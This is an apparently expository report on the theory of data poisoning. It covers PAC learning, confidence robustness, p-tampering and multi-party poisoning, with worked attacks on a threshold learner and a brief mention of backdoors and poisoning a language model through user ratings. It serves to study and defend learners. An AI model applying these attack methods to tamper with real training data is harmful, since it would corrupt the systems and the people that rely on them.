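# Robustness of learning algorithms to computationally bounded data poisoning: confidence robustness and chosen-instance robustness

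## Background: learners, errors and tampered training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of the training data so that the learning algorithm, run as usual, produces a classifier that makes mistakes the attacker wants. The more examples the attacker has to change, the more robust the algorithm is. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, defined two measures of this robustness for attackers with limited computing time. Confidence robustness concerns an attacker who wants a high overall error rate, and chosen-instance robustness concerns one who wants a mistake on a particular test case. Both definitions build on the standard theory of learning from random examples and on complexity theory's notion of an efficient algorithm.

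### Learning from random examples

The theory starts with a set X of possible instances, such as emails, images or numbers, and a function c, the concept, that gives every instance its correct label. The learner L is the training algorithm. It does not know c, but it receives m training examples, each a pair (x, c(x)) of an instance and its label, and outputs a function h, the hypothesis, that predicts a label for any instance. A poisoning attacker changes h indirectly, by tampering with the training examples that L receives.

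The instances are drawn independently at random from one probability distribution D over X. The learner knows neither c nor D, but it knows a class of candidate concepts that contains c. After training, h is applied to instances drawn from the same D. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates the reason for this assumption with an animal that has learned on the savannah which plants are good to eat. What it learned may be useless in a rain forest.

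The risk of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a fresh random instance:

risk(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], with x drawn from D.

Risk is an average over instances, so a mistake on a rare instance adds almost nothing to it. A hypothesis can therefore have a tiny risk and still be wrong on the one instance someone cares about. For this reason, the study of robustness needs a measure for single test instances as well as one for risk.

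No learner is certain to achieve a small risk, because the randomly drawn training set may be unrepresentative. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) therefore proposed a weaker criterion, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner PAC-learns a class of concepts if, for every concept c in the class, every distribution D, and every error parameter ε and confidence parameter δ between 0 and 1, it outputs a hypothesis of risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough examples. Valiant used a single parameter for both bounds and noted that two would be more precise, and later authors use two.

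The error parameter ε limits how often the learned hypothesis may be wrong on instances. The confidence parameter δ limits how often, across training sets, the learner may produce a hypothesis whose risk exceeds ε. The confidence of a learner at ε is the probability, over the training data, that its hypothesis has risk below ε. PAC learning in effect requires this confidence to be at least 1 − δ.

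### A running example: thresholds on [0,1]

Let the instances be numbers drawn uniformly from the interval [0,1], and let the concept label a number positive if it is at least 1/2 and negative otherwise. The learner knows that the concept is a threshold of this kind but does not know where the threshold lies. It looks through its training examples and outputs the smallest positive one as its own threshold. (If no example is positive, it outputs 1.)

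Suppose the learner receives only 0.31, 0.58 and 0.83. The last two are positive, so it outputs 0.58 as its threshold. The resulting hypothesis mislabels exactly the numbers from 1/2 up to 0.58. Since the instances are uniformly distributed, the risk equals the length of that interval, 0.08. The learner can err only by placing its threshold too high.

Suppose m = 100. The risk is at least 0.02 exactly when the learner's threshold is at least 0.52, which happens exactly when no training example falls between 0.5 and 0.52. One random example misses this interval with probability 0.98. The examples are independent, so the probability that all 100 miss it, and the risk is therefore at least 0.02, is 0.98^100, or about 0.13.

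The confidence of this learner at ε = 0.02 is therefore about 0.87. Its average risk is 1/101, or about 0.01, but about 13% of training sets lead to a hypothesis with at least twice that risk. In poisoning terms, a risk of at least 0.02 is the bad event, which an attacker wants to cause, and 0.13 is its initial failure probability, the chance that it occurs without an attack.

The same argument works for any ε up to 1/2. The probability of a risk of at least ε is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), and this falls to δ or below once

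m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(1/δ).

For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 150 examples. Wortman Vaughan (2011), in *Introduction to the PAC Model*, proves a similar bound for every distribution on [0,1] and every position of the true threshold. Her learner places its threshold midway between the largest negative and the smallest positive example. This can err on either side of the true threshold, so she adds two failure probabilities and obtains ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which raises the number of examples to 185.

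A failure probability of 0.13 is a minor defect when failures come only from bad luck. Using 300 examples instead of 100 reduces it to about 0.002. Servedio explains that, in general, one can also run the learner several times on fresh data, test each hypothesis on some further examples, and keep the best. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so much of the PAC literature hardly mentions δ after the definitions. These methods all assume that nobody has tampered with the data.

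### Poisoning, and where the idea comes from

An attacker can interfere at two main points. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a test instance so that an already fixed hypothesis misclassifies it. With the learned threshold at 0.58, an attacker could shift the instance 0.60 to 0.57, and the hypothesis would label it negative although the correct label is still positive. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training set and leaves the test instance unchanged. If the attacker replaces one training example with the number 0.1, falsely labeled positive, the threshold learner outputs 0.1 or less and the risk rises to at least 0.4.

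That attack uses a false label, which someone who checked the data could spot. A subtler attacker uses only correct labels but makes the sample unrepresentative. It replaces the examples that land just above 1/2 with positive examples from further up, leaving a gap where the learner most needs data.

Poisoning is a practical worry because few organisations produce all their own training data. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point to the practice of collecting examples from anonymous sources on the web. One of their cases concerns SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages labelled "spam" or "legitimate". An attacker sends spam full of words that are common in ordinary mail. These messages enter the training set correctly labelled as spam, and the filter begins to give legitimate mail a higher spam score. The survey also covers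 backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a weakness during training and later triggers it with a special test input. The two robustness measures do not cover backdoors, because they concern attackers who change only training data.

The theoretical study of tampered examples is almost as old as PAC learning. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, trace it to Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985). In Valiant's model of malicious noise, each time the learner requests a training example, there is a fixed probability, independent of other requests, that an adversary supplies it. The adversary can choose any example, with a true or false label. It knows the concept, the distribution and the learner's current internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Valiant suspected that learning under such conditions is "only feasible with very low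 error rates". Kearns and Li formally supported this suspicion with general upper bounds on the rate of malicious error that any learner can tolerate, even with unlimited computing time.

Under malicious noise, the adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples, whereas in the other poisoning attacks in this subject, the attacker chooses which examples to change, up to a limit called its budget. Kearns and Li noted that their results also cover a similar adversary, who may modify a fixed fraction of the sample in any manner.

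The other source of this work is computer security. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on learning systems, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. Causative attacks, which include poisoning, work through the training data, while exploratory attacks only probe a trained system. They also placed attacks on a continuous scale according to how specific the goal is. At one end, a targeted attacker wants the detector to let through one particular exploit. At the other, an indiscriminate attacker is satisfied if it lets through any exploit.

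The two robustness measures are near opposite ends of that scale. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that other authors call their chosen-instance attacks targeted. An attack on confidence is closer to the indiscriminate end, because the attacker can make the hypothesis mislabel any instances whose total probability reaches ε.

### Polynomial time, oracles and the comparison with encryption

The 2018 definitions differ from malicious noise by limiting the attacker's computation. Complexity theory counts an algorithm as efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in the length of its input. Valiant likewise wrote of "a feasible (i.e., polynomial) number of steps". For an input of length 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The criterion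 is coarse, because it describes how running time grows and does not apply to a single training set of fixed size. It also counts a running time of n^50 as efficient, although such an algorithm would be too slow to use. Theorists accept this because the class of efficient algorithms then hardly depends on the details of the machine.

A polynomial-time attacker is a randomised algorithm whose running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the training data. This restriction matters because the obvious way to plan a poisoning attack is to try every possible change to the data. There are more than 17 trillion ways to choose ten examples out of a hundred, and about 10^241 ways to choose a hundred out of ten thousand. For each choice, the attacker must also decide what to put in place of the chosen examples.

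An algorithm has oracle access to a function if it can submit inputs and receive the outputs without seeing how the function works inside. Each query counts as one step. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give their attacker three oracles: the learner L, the concept c, and a sampler that returns a fresh random instance from D on each call. In the threshold example, the attacker can submit a doctored list of a hundred examples to L and see the threshold it returns. It can then estimate the risk of the resulting hypothesis by drawing 10,000 fresh instances from the sampler and finding the fraction on which the hypothesis and c disagree. The attacker can't get the exact risk this way, but if the true risk is 0.02, the estimate will usually be within 0.003 of it.

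Such an attacker doesn't need to know how the learner works, so the same attack can be used against other learners without change. The oracle for L is also realistic when the learner is efficient and its algorithm is public, since the attacker can then run a copy. The oracle for c is a stronger assumption because it supplies the correct label of any instance on demand, which in practice may mean paying people to label instances.

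The reason for limiting the attacker's computing power comes from cryptography. An opponent with unlimited time can break almost any encryption by trying every key until the message makes sense. The only exceptions are a few schemes that need a secret key as long as the message. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and the encryption is secure only because no known method finds the right one in a feasible time, which is enough for most purposes.

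Valiant had already used this kind of hardness to show that some functions cannot be learned efficiently. If a cipher stays secure even against someone who has seen its output on polynomially many inputs of their own choosing, then no efficient algorithm can learn the function it computes, although that function is easy to evaluate. Hardness might also protect a learner from attack, and a 2018 result gave some reason to hope so. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that an attacker with unlimited computation can make a bad event almost certain by changing roughly √m of the m training examples while keeping every label correct, provided that the event was not too improbable to begin with. Their proof shows that the damaging changes exist but gives no fast way to find them. It therefore left open whether a learner could be safe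 in the way an encrypted message is, where the key exists but no efficient attacker can find it.

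## Online and offline attackers: what each sees and how its changes are counted

A poisoning attacker is limited by more than computing time. An online attacker must decide whether and how to change each example before seeing the next, while an offline attacker can read the whole data set before choosing which examples to change. It also matters whether the limit on changes applies to the average over many attacks or to each attack. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's definition of tampering specifies these points, and both of their robustness measures use it.

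### The definition of tampering

The honest training set is a sequence u = (u₁, …, u_m) of correctly labelled pairs u_i = (x_i, c(x_i)), where the instances x_i are drawn independently from D. The attacker turns u into a sequence v = (v₁, …, v_m) of the same length, and the learner trains on v.

An online tampering algorithm A goes through the positions in order. At position i it receives the current honest example, together with the earlier examples as it left them, and outputs

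v_i = A(v₁, …, v_{i−1}, u_i).

The algorithm may use randomness. It can pass u_i on unchanged or put another example in its place, but it can't revise the choice later, and it knows nothing about the coming examples except their distribution. An offline tampering algorithm receives the whole sequence before it changes anything:

(v₁, …, v_m) = A(u₁, …, u_m).

An offline attacker can simulate any online attacker by processing the examples in order, so a learner is at least as robust against online attackers as against offline ones.

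Both kinds of attacker must obey a support condition: every v_i must lie in the support of the distribution from which u_i came, which is the set of outcomes with positive probability. Since honest examples always carry the label c(x), the attacker may not insert a falsely labelled example. (In the threshold problem, the numbers in [0,1] must be treated as rounded to finitely many digits, because otherwise every single number would have probability zero.) This condition makes an attack plausible, in that nobody can expose it by checking labels one at a time. The sequence as a whole may still look odd, for example if the attacker inserts the same rare instance fifty times.

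An attacker who is free to use false labels can do everything that an attacker bound by the support condition can. The condition therefore strengthens results about successful attacks and weakens results about safe learners.

Efficiency again means polynomial running time, with the size of the training set measured in bits. The cost of an attack is the Hamming distance d(u, v), the number of positions i at which v_i differs from u_i. The attack has average budget at most b if

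E[d(u, v)] ≤ b,

where the expectation runs over the honest data and the attacker's own random choices.

The attack that leaves a gap just above 1/2 in the threshold learner's data is online. With 100 training examples, the attacker replaces each one that falls between 0.5 and 0.52 with the number 0.9, correctly labelled positive, and leaves the others unchanged. The bad event, a risk of at least 0.02, then always occurs. On average, two examples fall in the interval, so the average budget is 2.

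### What the oracles supply

That attack relied on knowing how the learner chooses its threshold. An attacker can do without this knowledge if it has the three oracles, which give it access to the learner L, the concept c and samples from D.

Without access to the learner, the attacker can't tell harmful training sets from harmless ones. Suppose a different learner outputs the largest negative example as its threshold. Clearing the interval just above 1/2 doesn't change this learner's output, and the attacker should have cleared the interval just below 1/2 instead. An attacker who can't query L has to use a substitute learner and hope it behaves like L.

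The sampler matters most to an online attacker, who needs it to look ahead. To judge a candidate for position i, the attacker fills the remaining positions with fresh random examples, trains the learner on the result and checks whether the bad event occurs. By repeating this many times, the attacker estimates how likely the bad event is with that candidate in place. Without the sampler, the attacker could not run these simulations or find new replacements, and could only repeat examples it had already seen. An offline attacker would lose less, because it could use the m honest examples as random ones.

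An attacker without the concept, which supplies labels, may mislabel any new instance it inserts and can't measure the risk of a hypothesis. To recognise an error on one chosen test point, it needs only that point's true label. A sampler that returned labelled pairs would make up for most of what the attacker lacks without the concept.

### Average budgets and hard limits

An average budget lets the number of changes vary widely between runs. An attack that changes nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and changes 1,000 examples in the other has an average budget of 10, which is misleading if a data owner would notice a thousand altered records. A worst-case budget rules out such attacks by limiting the number of changes on every run. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) had used a limit of this kind, at most a fraction p of the examples on every run. Mahloujifar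 and Mahmoody switched to the average, which they considered more natural for measuring robustness.

A worst-case budget of b is also an average budget of b. For the other direction one needs Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity with mean at most b exceeds kb with probability at most 1/k. Let T be the number of changes that an attack of average budget b makes, and let ρ be its success probability. Now alter the attack so that it stops changing examples once it has made kb changes. On every run with T ≤ kb, the altered attack produces the same training set as the original. The two can differ only when T > kb, so

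Pr[altered attack succeeds] ≥ ρ − Pr[T > kb] ≥ ρ − 1/k.

The altered attack is still plausible, since the examples it leaves alone have correct labels. It is also still online, but the attacker now has to keep a count of its changes, because it cannot determine that number from the tampered examples alone.

An attack on a million examples might have an average budget of 3,000 changes and a success probability of 0.99. With k = 10, the attacker never changes more than 30,000 examples, or 3% of the data, and still succeeds with probability at least 0.89. Raising that guarantee to 0.98 requires k = 100 and a limit of 300,000. The attacker therefore needs a much larger limit to guarantee near-certain success than to guarantee a fairly high probability of it. Markov's inequality covers the worst-case distribution of T, and real attacks often lose much less success probability than it allows. If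 the attacker on the threshold learner stops after four changes, twice the average, it fails in about 5% of runs, while Markov's inequality allows for up to 50%.

### What it costs to act before the data is complete

An offline attacker has no advantage over an online one against the threshold learner, because the attacker must remove the examples in the interval and an online attacker recognises each of them on arrival. In other cases the gap between them can be large, as an example made up for this report shows.

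Suppose there are m = 10,000 examples, each with a feature bit set by a fair coin toss. A badly designed learner mislabels a certain test point exactly when example 1's bit equals the majority bit among the other 9,999. Without an attack, this happens with probability 1/2.

An offline attacker compares the bit of example 1 with the majority bit of the other examples. Half the time they agree, and the attacker changes nothing. Otherwise, it replaces example 1 with a correctly labelled example that has the opposite bit. The error is certain either way, and the average budget is half an edit.

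An online attacker must finalize example 1 before any of the others arrive. Suppose its bit is 1. The attacker can then cause the error only by making sure that at least 5,000 of the other examples also have the bit 1. Its best strategy is to change nothing until the number of ones still needed equals the number of examples still to come, and then turn every 0 into a 1. The other examples then contain exactly 5,000 ones, so the number of edits equals the amount by which the honest data fell short of 5,000. Once example 1 was fixed, no attacker could have caused the error with fewer edits.

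The number of ones among 9,999 fair coin tosses has a mean of 4,999.5 and a standard deviation of about 50. Its average shortfall below 5,000, counted as zero when there is none, is about 20. The online attacker therefore needs about 20 edits on average, 40 times as many as the offline attacker. Accepting a 99% chance of success would reduce the online attacker's average by at most one or two edits. The offline attacker's average stays at half an edit as m increases, while the online attacker's grows as about 0.2·√m and reaches 200 edits for a million examples.

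The gap between online and offline attackers depends on the order in which the examples arrive. If the decisive example came last, an online attacker would also need only half an edit.

### When chance decides which examples the attacker may change

The p-tampering model, which preceded these definitions, did not let the attacker choose which examples to change. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody used it against learners in 2017. It is a version of Valiant's malicious noise in which the attacker must use correct labels. Each training example becomes changeable with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker sees each changeable example and may replace it with any correctly labelled one, while the other examples stay as they are.

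The attacker is much weaker when it cannot choose which examples to change. With p = 0.1, about ten of the threshold learner's hundred examples are changeable, and the attacker succeeds only if these include every example between 0.5 and 0.52. Its best strategy is to replace the changeable examples in that interval. The probability that no unchangeable example lies there is (1 − 0.02·0.9)^100, or about 0.16, compared with 0.13 without an attack. An attacker that chooses its own targets can always cause the same bad event, with an average of two changes.

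The 2017 result was a general guarantee for such attackers. If the bad event has initial probability μ, then against any deterministic learner a polynomial-time p-tampering attacker can raise it by approximately p·μ(1 − μ)/(1 − p(1 − μ)), which brings the total to

μ / (1 − p(1 − μ)).

The bad event is as likely as it would be if, each time the training set was harmless, it were completely redrawn with probability p. For small p the gain is roughly p·μ(1 − μ), so it is proportional to the share of the data that the attacker can reach. Raising a 1% failure probability to 50% through such redraws takes p = 0.99, which is nearly the whole training set. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* extended the guarantee to losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, for which the 2017 attack had achieved at most a third as much in polynomial time.

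In the original attack, whenever an example becomes changeable, the attacker provisionally keeps it, fills the remaining positions at random and trains the learner. If the bad event occurs, the example stays. If not, the attacker replaces it with a fresh random draw, without testing the new one. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the term p-resetting for attacks that can only keep a changeable example or replace it once with a random one. Their improved resetting attack raises μ to about μ(1 + p)/(1 + pμ), which is always less than 2μ.

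They also showed that p-tampering can't prevent PAC learning for any p below 1, as long as the class contains a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly and any such hypothesis is good enough when nobody interferes. The examples the attacker couldn't change form an unbiased random sample, since chance selected them without regard to their content. A hypothesis that fits all the data also fits that sample, so it has low risk if the sample is large. With 1,000 examples instead of 100, the attack on the threshold learner at p = 0.1 succeeds about once in 80 million runs. This is consistent with the guaranteed gain, which shrinks along with μ.

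The argument fails if the attacker can see an example before deciding whether to change it. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove this with a small learning problem. For a budget of 10% of the data, the problem has 20 equally likely instances and two possible concepts, one that labels every instance negative and one that labels only instance 20 positive. The attacker replaces every appearance of instance 20 with instance 19, labelled negative. This changes about 5% of the examples, so the budget is almost always sufficient. The learner then receives the same kind of data under both concepts and can only guess the label of instance 20. A wrong guess gives a risk of 0.05, and more data does not help. If the attacker had to decide whether to change each example before seeing it, PAC learning would still be possible, by the same reasoning as for p-tampering.

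### Several data providers

Training data often comes from several organisations, and an attacker who controls one of them controls all of its examples. The analysis of p-tampering assumed that the attacker's chances of reaching different examples are independent, which fails here. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) covers this case. Its attacker corrupts some of the data providers at the start, but may control them only partially: given the examples before it, the distribution of each example from a corrupted provider may differ from the honest one by at most p in statistical distance. The attacker can meet this condition by sending an honest example with probability 1 − p and an example of its choice otherwise.

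Let q be p times the share of providers under the attacker's control. The attack then raises the probability of any bad event from μ to

μ^(1−q).

The attack works online and uses only correct labels. Suppose ten hospitals pool their records and the bad event initially has a 1% chance of happening. An attacker who fully controls one hospital can raise this to 1.6%. Full control of five hospitals raises it to 10%, and of nine to 63%.

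The preprint *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) explains how the proof handles the dependence. The attacker uses a more persistent form of the 2017 attack, drawing candidates until a rehearsal ends in the bad event. The polynomial-time version has a slightly lower success probability. The analysis requires only that every position in the training sequence be changeable with the same probability q, whatever the dependence between positions. Choosing the corrupted providers at random meets this requirement. Since a random choice achieves μ^(1−q) on average, at least one choice achieves it too.

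Ordinary p-tampering is the special case q = p, and the new bound improves on the old one. Raising a probability from 1% to 50% takes 85% of the data under the new bound, compared with 99% under the old one. The new bound can't be improved much, because for the threshold learner with μ = 0.13 and p = 0.1, the bound μ^(1−p) gives 0.162 and the best possible attack achieves 0.163. When chance or the choice of providers determines which examples an attacker can reach, a large gain requires control of a constant fraction of the data. Later sections describe attacks that need only about √m changes, but these require that the attacker can choose which examples to change.

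### Attackers who never see the training data

Some attackers have to submit their examples without seeing anyone else's. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) examines how much this weakens them. A data-oblivious attacker knows the learning algorithm and the distribution of the data but not the sample that the learner will use. A data-aware attacker, like an offline attacker, sees the sample before submitting any examples.

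In the made-up feature-bit case, an oblivious attacker could set the bit to 1 in example 1 and in about 230 other examples, and would then succeed with probability 99%. About half of the 230 bits would have been 1 anyway, so this attacker makes about 115 real changes, compared with 20 for the online attacker and an average of half a change for the offline one.

Deng and colleagues proved a separation between oblivious and data-aware attackers for the Lasso, a method that fits a linear formula to data and penalises large coefficients so that most of them become zero. Users treat the features with non-zero coefficients as relevant. The attacker adds a fixed number of rows to the data and wins if the set of selected features changes. A limit on the size of the entries prevents a single enormous row from deciding the outcome. For any number of added rows and any two probabilities, such as 1%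 and 99%, there is a regression problem in which no oblivious attacker wins with probability above the first, while some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least the second.

The proof uses very many irrelevant features. In a random sample, each has a small chance of being unstable, meaning that a few added rows would make the learner select it. With so many features, at least one is almost certainly unstable. A data-aware attacker examines the sample to find an unstable feature and uses all its added rows to target that feature. The oblivious attacker can't tell the irrelevant features apart, and the size limit prevents it from targeting all of them at once, so it has to guess which one is unstable.

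Deng and colleagues also simulated attackers who see part of the data. In a synthetic sample of 300 rows and 500,000 features, the oblivious attacker had to add far more rows on average than the fully informed one. Similarly, in two sets of gene measurements, one from 171 patients and one from 187 smokers, an attacker who had seen half the data still could not identify the most vulnerable gene. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, the number of added rows needed fell faster as the attacker's knowledge grew. The team attributed this to the data being less noisy.

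They concluded that keeping training data secret can be a defence in its own right, for example when organisations train a model jointly under a cryptographic protocol that hides each one's records from the others. The algorithm can still be published in full, just as a cipher can be public while its key is secret. The theorem covers only feature selection with specially chosen parameters and an attacker who may add rows with arbitrary labels. It gives no bound on confidence or on errors at a chosen test point. It also doesn't help against the online attacker of the 2018 definition, who reads every example as it passes.

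### Learners that go on training

Many systems keep learning after their release, for instance from users' ratings of a language model's answers. An attacker among the users can watch how the model changes and adapt the next poisoned example. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier certificates of robustness, which are proven upper bounds on the damage any attacker can do, covered only attackers who poison a data set before training begins. The paper presents a method for certifying learners against adaptive attackers.

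In this model, the learner holds a parameter θ, which may be a long list of numbers, and updates it after each example. Each example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability p and is otherwise honest. As in p-tampering, the attacker doesn't choose which examples it controls. It sees the full training history, has unlimited computing power and may submit any point from a permitted set, and the labels need not be correct. It aims to maximise the long-run average of some loss ℓ(θ).

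The certificate depends on a function λ of the parameter, which the analyst is free to choose. Write θ′ for the parameter after the next update. For every λ, the attacker's long-run average loss is at most the maximum of

E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ)

over all parameters θ and all permitted poison points. In a steady state the distribution of θ′ is the same as that of θ, so the first two terms cancel on average and only the loss remains. An average can't exceed a maximum, and the bound follows. A badly chosen λ gives a valid but useless bound, so the analyst looks for the one that makes the maximum smallest.

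For example, suppose the learner estimates a one-dimensional mean by moving its estimate θ a fraction η of the way towards each new number z, so that θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz. Honest numbers average 0, the attacker may submit anything between −1 and 1, and the loss is θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the expression above reduces to the expected value of z, which is at most p. Therefore, no adaptive strategy can push the average estimate above p, and an attacker who always submits 1 reaches p.

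Bose and colleagues showed how to compute such bounds for mean estimation and for binary linear classifiers, when the defence is to add noise or penalise large parameters. They set the strength of the defence by minimising the loss on honest data plus a multiple of the certified bound. For other learners the general theorem still holds, but finding a useful λ may be too hard. The certificates also assume that poisoned examples arrive at random with a fixed probability, so they don't cover an attacker who sees each honest example first and decides which to replace.

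## Confidence robustness: forcing a bad hypothesis

Confidence robustness concerns attacks that lower the learner's confidence at ε, the probability that training produces a hypothesis of risk below ε. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody define the adversarial confidence as the same probability when a tampering algorithm A alters the training set before the learner receives it:

Conf_A(m, c, ε) = Pr[risk(h) < ε], where h = L(A(u)).

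Here u is an honest training set of m examples labelled by c, and the probability is over the draw of u and any random choices by A and L. The risk is still measured on fresh, honest instances from D, because the attacker tampers only with training data. A risk of exactly ε counts as a failure. If A changes nothing, the formula gives the ordinary confidence, Conf(m, c, ε).

### The definition step by step

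The measure concerns attacks that push the confidence down from ρ to μ, where 0 < μ < ρ ≤ 1. Both letters stand for confidences here, so the attacker starts at the larger number, and the initial failure probability is at least 1 − ρ. The ρ-to-μ computational ε-confidence robustness of a learner L is at most b if there is a polynomial-time tampering algorithm A such that, for every concept c in the class with Conf(m, c, ε) ≤ ρ,

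- A has average budget at most b, and
- Conf_A(m, c, 0.99ε) ≤ μ.

Without the words "polynomial-time", this defines the measure for attackers with unlimited computation. The quantities b, ρ, μ and ε may all depend on m.

This definition fixes the attack algorithm before the concept, so one attack must work for every concept that meets the starting condition. The attack can still adapt to the concept c by querying it as an oracle. In the threshold example, if the true threshold t can lie anywhere in [0,1], clearing the interval from 0.5 to 0.52 works only when t = 1/2. A general attacker first finds t by binary search, querying the label of 1/2, then of 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Each query gives one more binary digit of t. The attacker then replaces every example between t and t + 0.02 with the number 1, which is positive for every t.

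Under the starting condition, the attack need not succeed on concepts where the learner hardly ever fails. With 100 examples and any t up to 0.98, the learner's confidence at 0.02 is about 0.87. If t = 0.99, the worst threshold the learner can output is 1, which gives a risk of only 0.01, so its confidence is exactly 1 and no correctly labelled training set can lower it. Setting ρ = 0.9 excludes such concepts and keeps the others. With ρ = 1, the condition would exclude nothing, so no attack would satisfy the definition at any budget.

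A value of ρ that is too low causes the opposite problem. The learner's confidence is above 0.8 for every threshold, so for ρ = 0.8 any algorithm satisfies the definition vacuously. Even an algorithm that never changes an example does, so the robustness is "at most 0". A small bound is evidence of weakness only if the learner's confidence is ρ or less for some concept.

### What a bound on robustness asserts

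Robustness of at most b means that an attack exists, so one working attack proves the bound. The robustness is the smallest b for which this holds, or the limit of such values if there is no smallest.

A bound of about m can nearly always be achieved. The attacker draws complete training sets from the sampler and trains the learner on each until one produces a bad hypothesis, then submits that set in place of the honest one. This takes about 1/(1 − ρ) attempts on average, which is feasible unless failures are extremely rare. Against a deterministic learner, the attack reduces the confidence practically to zero. A bound is therefore informative only if it is well below m. A later section proves a bound of order √m for deterministic learners with a constant initial failure probability.

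A robustness of more than b means that every polynomial-time algorithm fails on at least one concept that meets the starting condition. On that concept, the algorithm either changes more than b examples on average or leaves the confidence at 0.99ε greater than μ. This is much harder to prove, because the proof must cover every possible algorithm.

The 2018 measure also gives a defender only a weak guarantee. Suppose a class contains one concept that is very hard to attack and a thousand others on which a single change ruins the hypothesis. Every attack with a small budget fails on the hard concept, so the robustness is high, yet the learner is defenceless on nearly every concept. A defender needs a guarantee that covers all of them. In their work on p-tampering, Mahloujifar and colleagues defined such a guarantee, under which the learner must meet the PAC criterion against every attacker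 in a given family. The 2018 measure suits its intended use, proving that learners are vulnerable.

Limiting the attacker's computation can only raise the robustness. Every polynomial-time attack is also an unrestricted attack, so any b that is valid for efficient attackers is valid for unlimited ones. The converse may fail because the only attacks within budget b might take exponential time, in which case the computational robustness is larger than the unrestricted one.

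### Why the attacker gets one per cent of slack

A polynomial-time attacker can only estimate a hypothesis's risk from samples, and with a feasible number of samples it cannot reliably distinguish a risk of exactly 0.02 from one that is smaller by a billionth. The definition therefore measures confidence at ε before the attack and at 0.99ε after it.

With this slack, an imperfect test is enough. It must flag every hypothesis of risk at least ε and none of risk 0.99ε or less, but it may or may not flag those in between. Because the test flags every bad hypothesis, a flag occurs without an attack with probability at least 1 − ρ. Suppose the attacker raises this probability to 1 − μ. Every flagged hypothesis has risk above 0.99ε, so the confidence at 0.99ε is at most μ, as the definition requires. Mahloujifar and colleagues had used this argument for p-tampering attacks, and the 2018 definition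 takes its slack from that work.

The attacker draws n fresh instances and flags the hypothesis if the fraction on which it disagrees with c is at least 0.995ε, which is halfway between the two limits. The Chernoff bound limits the chance of a mistake. If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability λ, then for γ between 0 and 1, the observed fraction of successes is at least (1 + γ)λ with probability at most e^(−nλγ²/3) and at most (1 − γ)λ with probability at most e^(−nλγ²/2).

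For a hypothesis of risk 0.99ε, a false flag requires γ = 0.005/0.99, so its probability is at most e^(−nε/118,800). For one of risk ε, a missed flag requires γ = 0.005, and the probability is at most e^(−nε/80,000). Hypotheses further from the borderline are easier to classify. To keep the chance of a mistake below β, it is therefore enough to draw

n ≥ (118,800/ε) · ln(1/β)

instances. For ε = 0.02 and β = 0.01 this is about 27 million. The original proof used Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but ignores the fact that rare errors vary little in number, and it would require about 265 million. Both numbers are polynomial in 1/ε.

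An attack may need many such tests, but the sample size grows only logarithmically with their number. For a million tests with a total error probability of 1%, the attacker needs about 110 million instances per test. The constant 99/100 is for convenience. With a slack of 10%, the single test at ε = 0.02 would take about 250,000 instances.

The sample size also explains why the general theorem requires ε to be at least 1/poly(m), the inverse of some polynomial in m. If ε were 2^(−m), a hypothesis of risk ε would almost certainly make no errors on a sample of polynomial size, so it would look the same as a perfect one. The requirement excludes little of interest. The threshold learner's average risk is 1/(m + 1), so there is no point in asking whether it achieves an exponentially small risk.

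An attacker with unlimited computation can calculate the risk exactly, and *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar et al.) studies such attackers without slack. Comparisons between the two kinds of attacker must use the same slack for both. Otherwise, an efficient attacker could appear to need fewer changes than an unlimited one only because its goal is easier.

### How bad is a bad hypothesis?

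One can compute the threshold learner's robustness exactly. With 100 examples and ε = 0.02, clearing the critical interval takes two changes on average and reduces the confidence from 0.87 to zero. Because of the slack, the attacker only needs to clear the interval from t to t + 0.0198, which takes 1.98 changes on average.

No attacker can reach zero confidence with fewer changes. If any honest example remains in the shorter interval, the learner's threshold lies below t + 0.0198, whatever correctly labelled examples the attacker inserts elsewhere. The attacker must therefore change every honest example in that interval. An offline attacker that only needs to reduce confidence to 1% could leave alone the training sets with the most examples in the interval, but this would save less than a tenth of a change on average. These limits also apply to attackers with unlimited computing power, so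 computational hardness gives this learner no protection.

The attack reduces confidence at 0.02 to zero but does little damage to accuracy. Before the attack, the average risk is about 1%. Afterwards, the learner's threshold is at least t + 0.02, and for thresholds not too close to 1, the gap to the next honest example adds about another 1% on average. The average risk is then about 3%, so the hypothesis still labels about 97% of instances correctly. Zero confidence at 0.02 means only that the risk is never below 0.02, so a hypothesis with risk 0.021 counts as bad, just like one with risk 0.5.

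To learn how much damage an attacker can do, one has to look at several values of ε. For 100 examples and t = 1/2, and leaving out the slack, the threshold learner's figures are:

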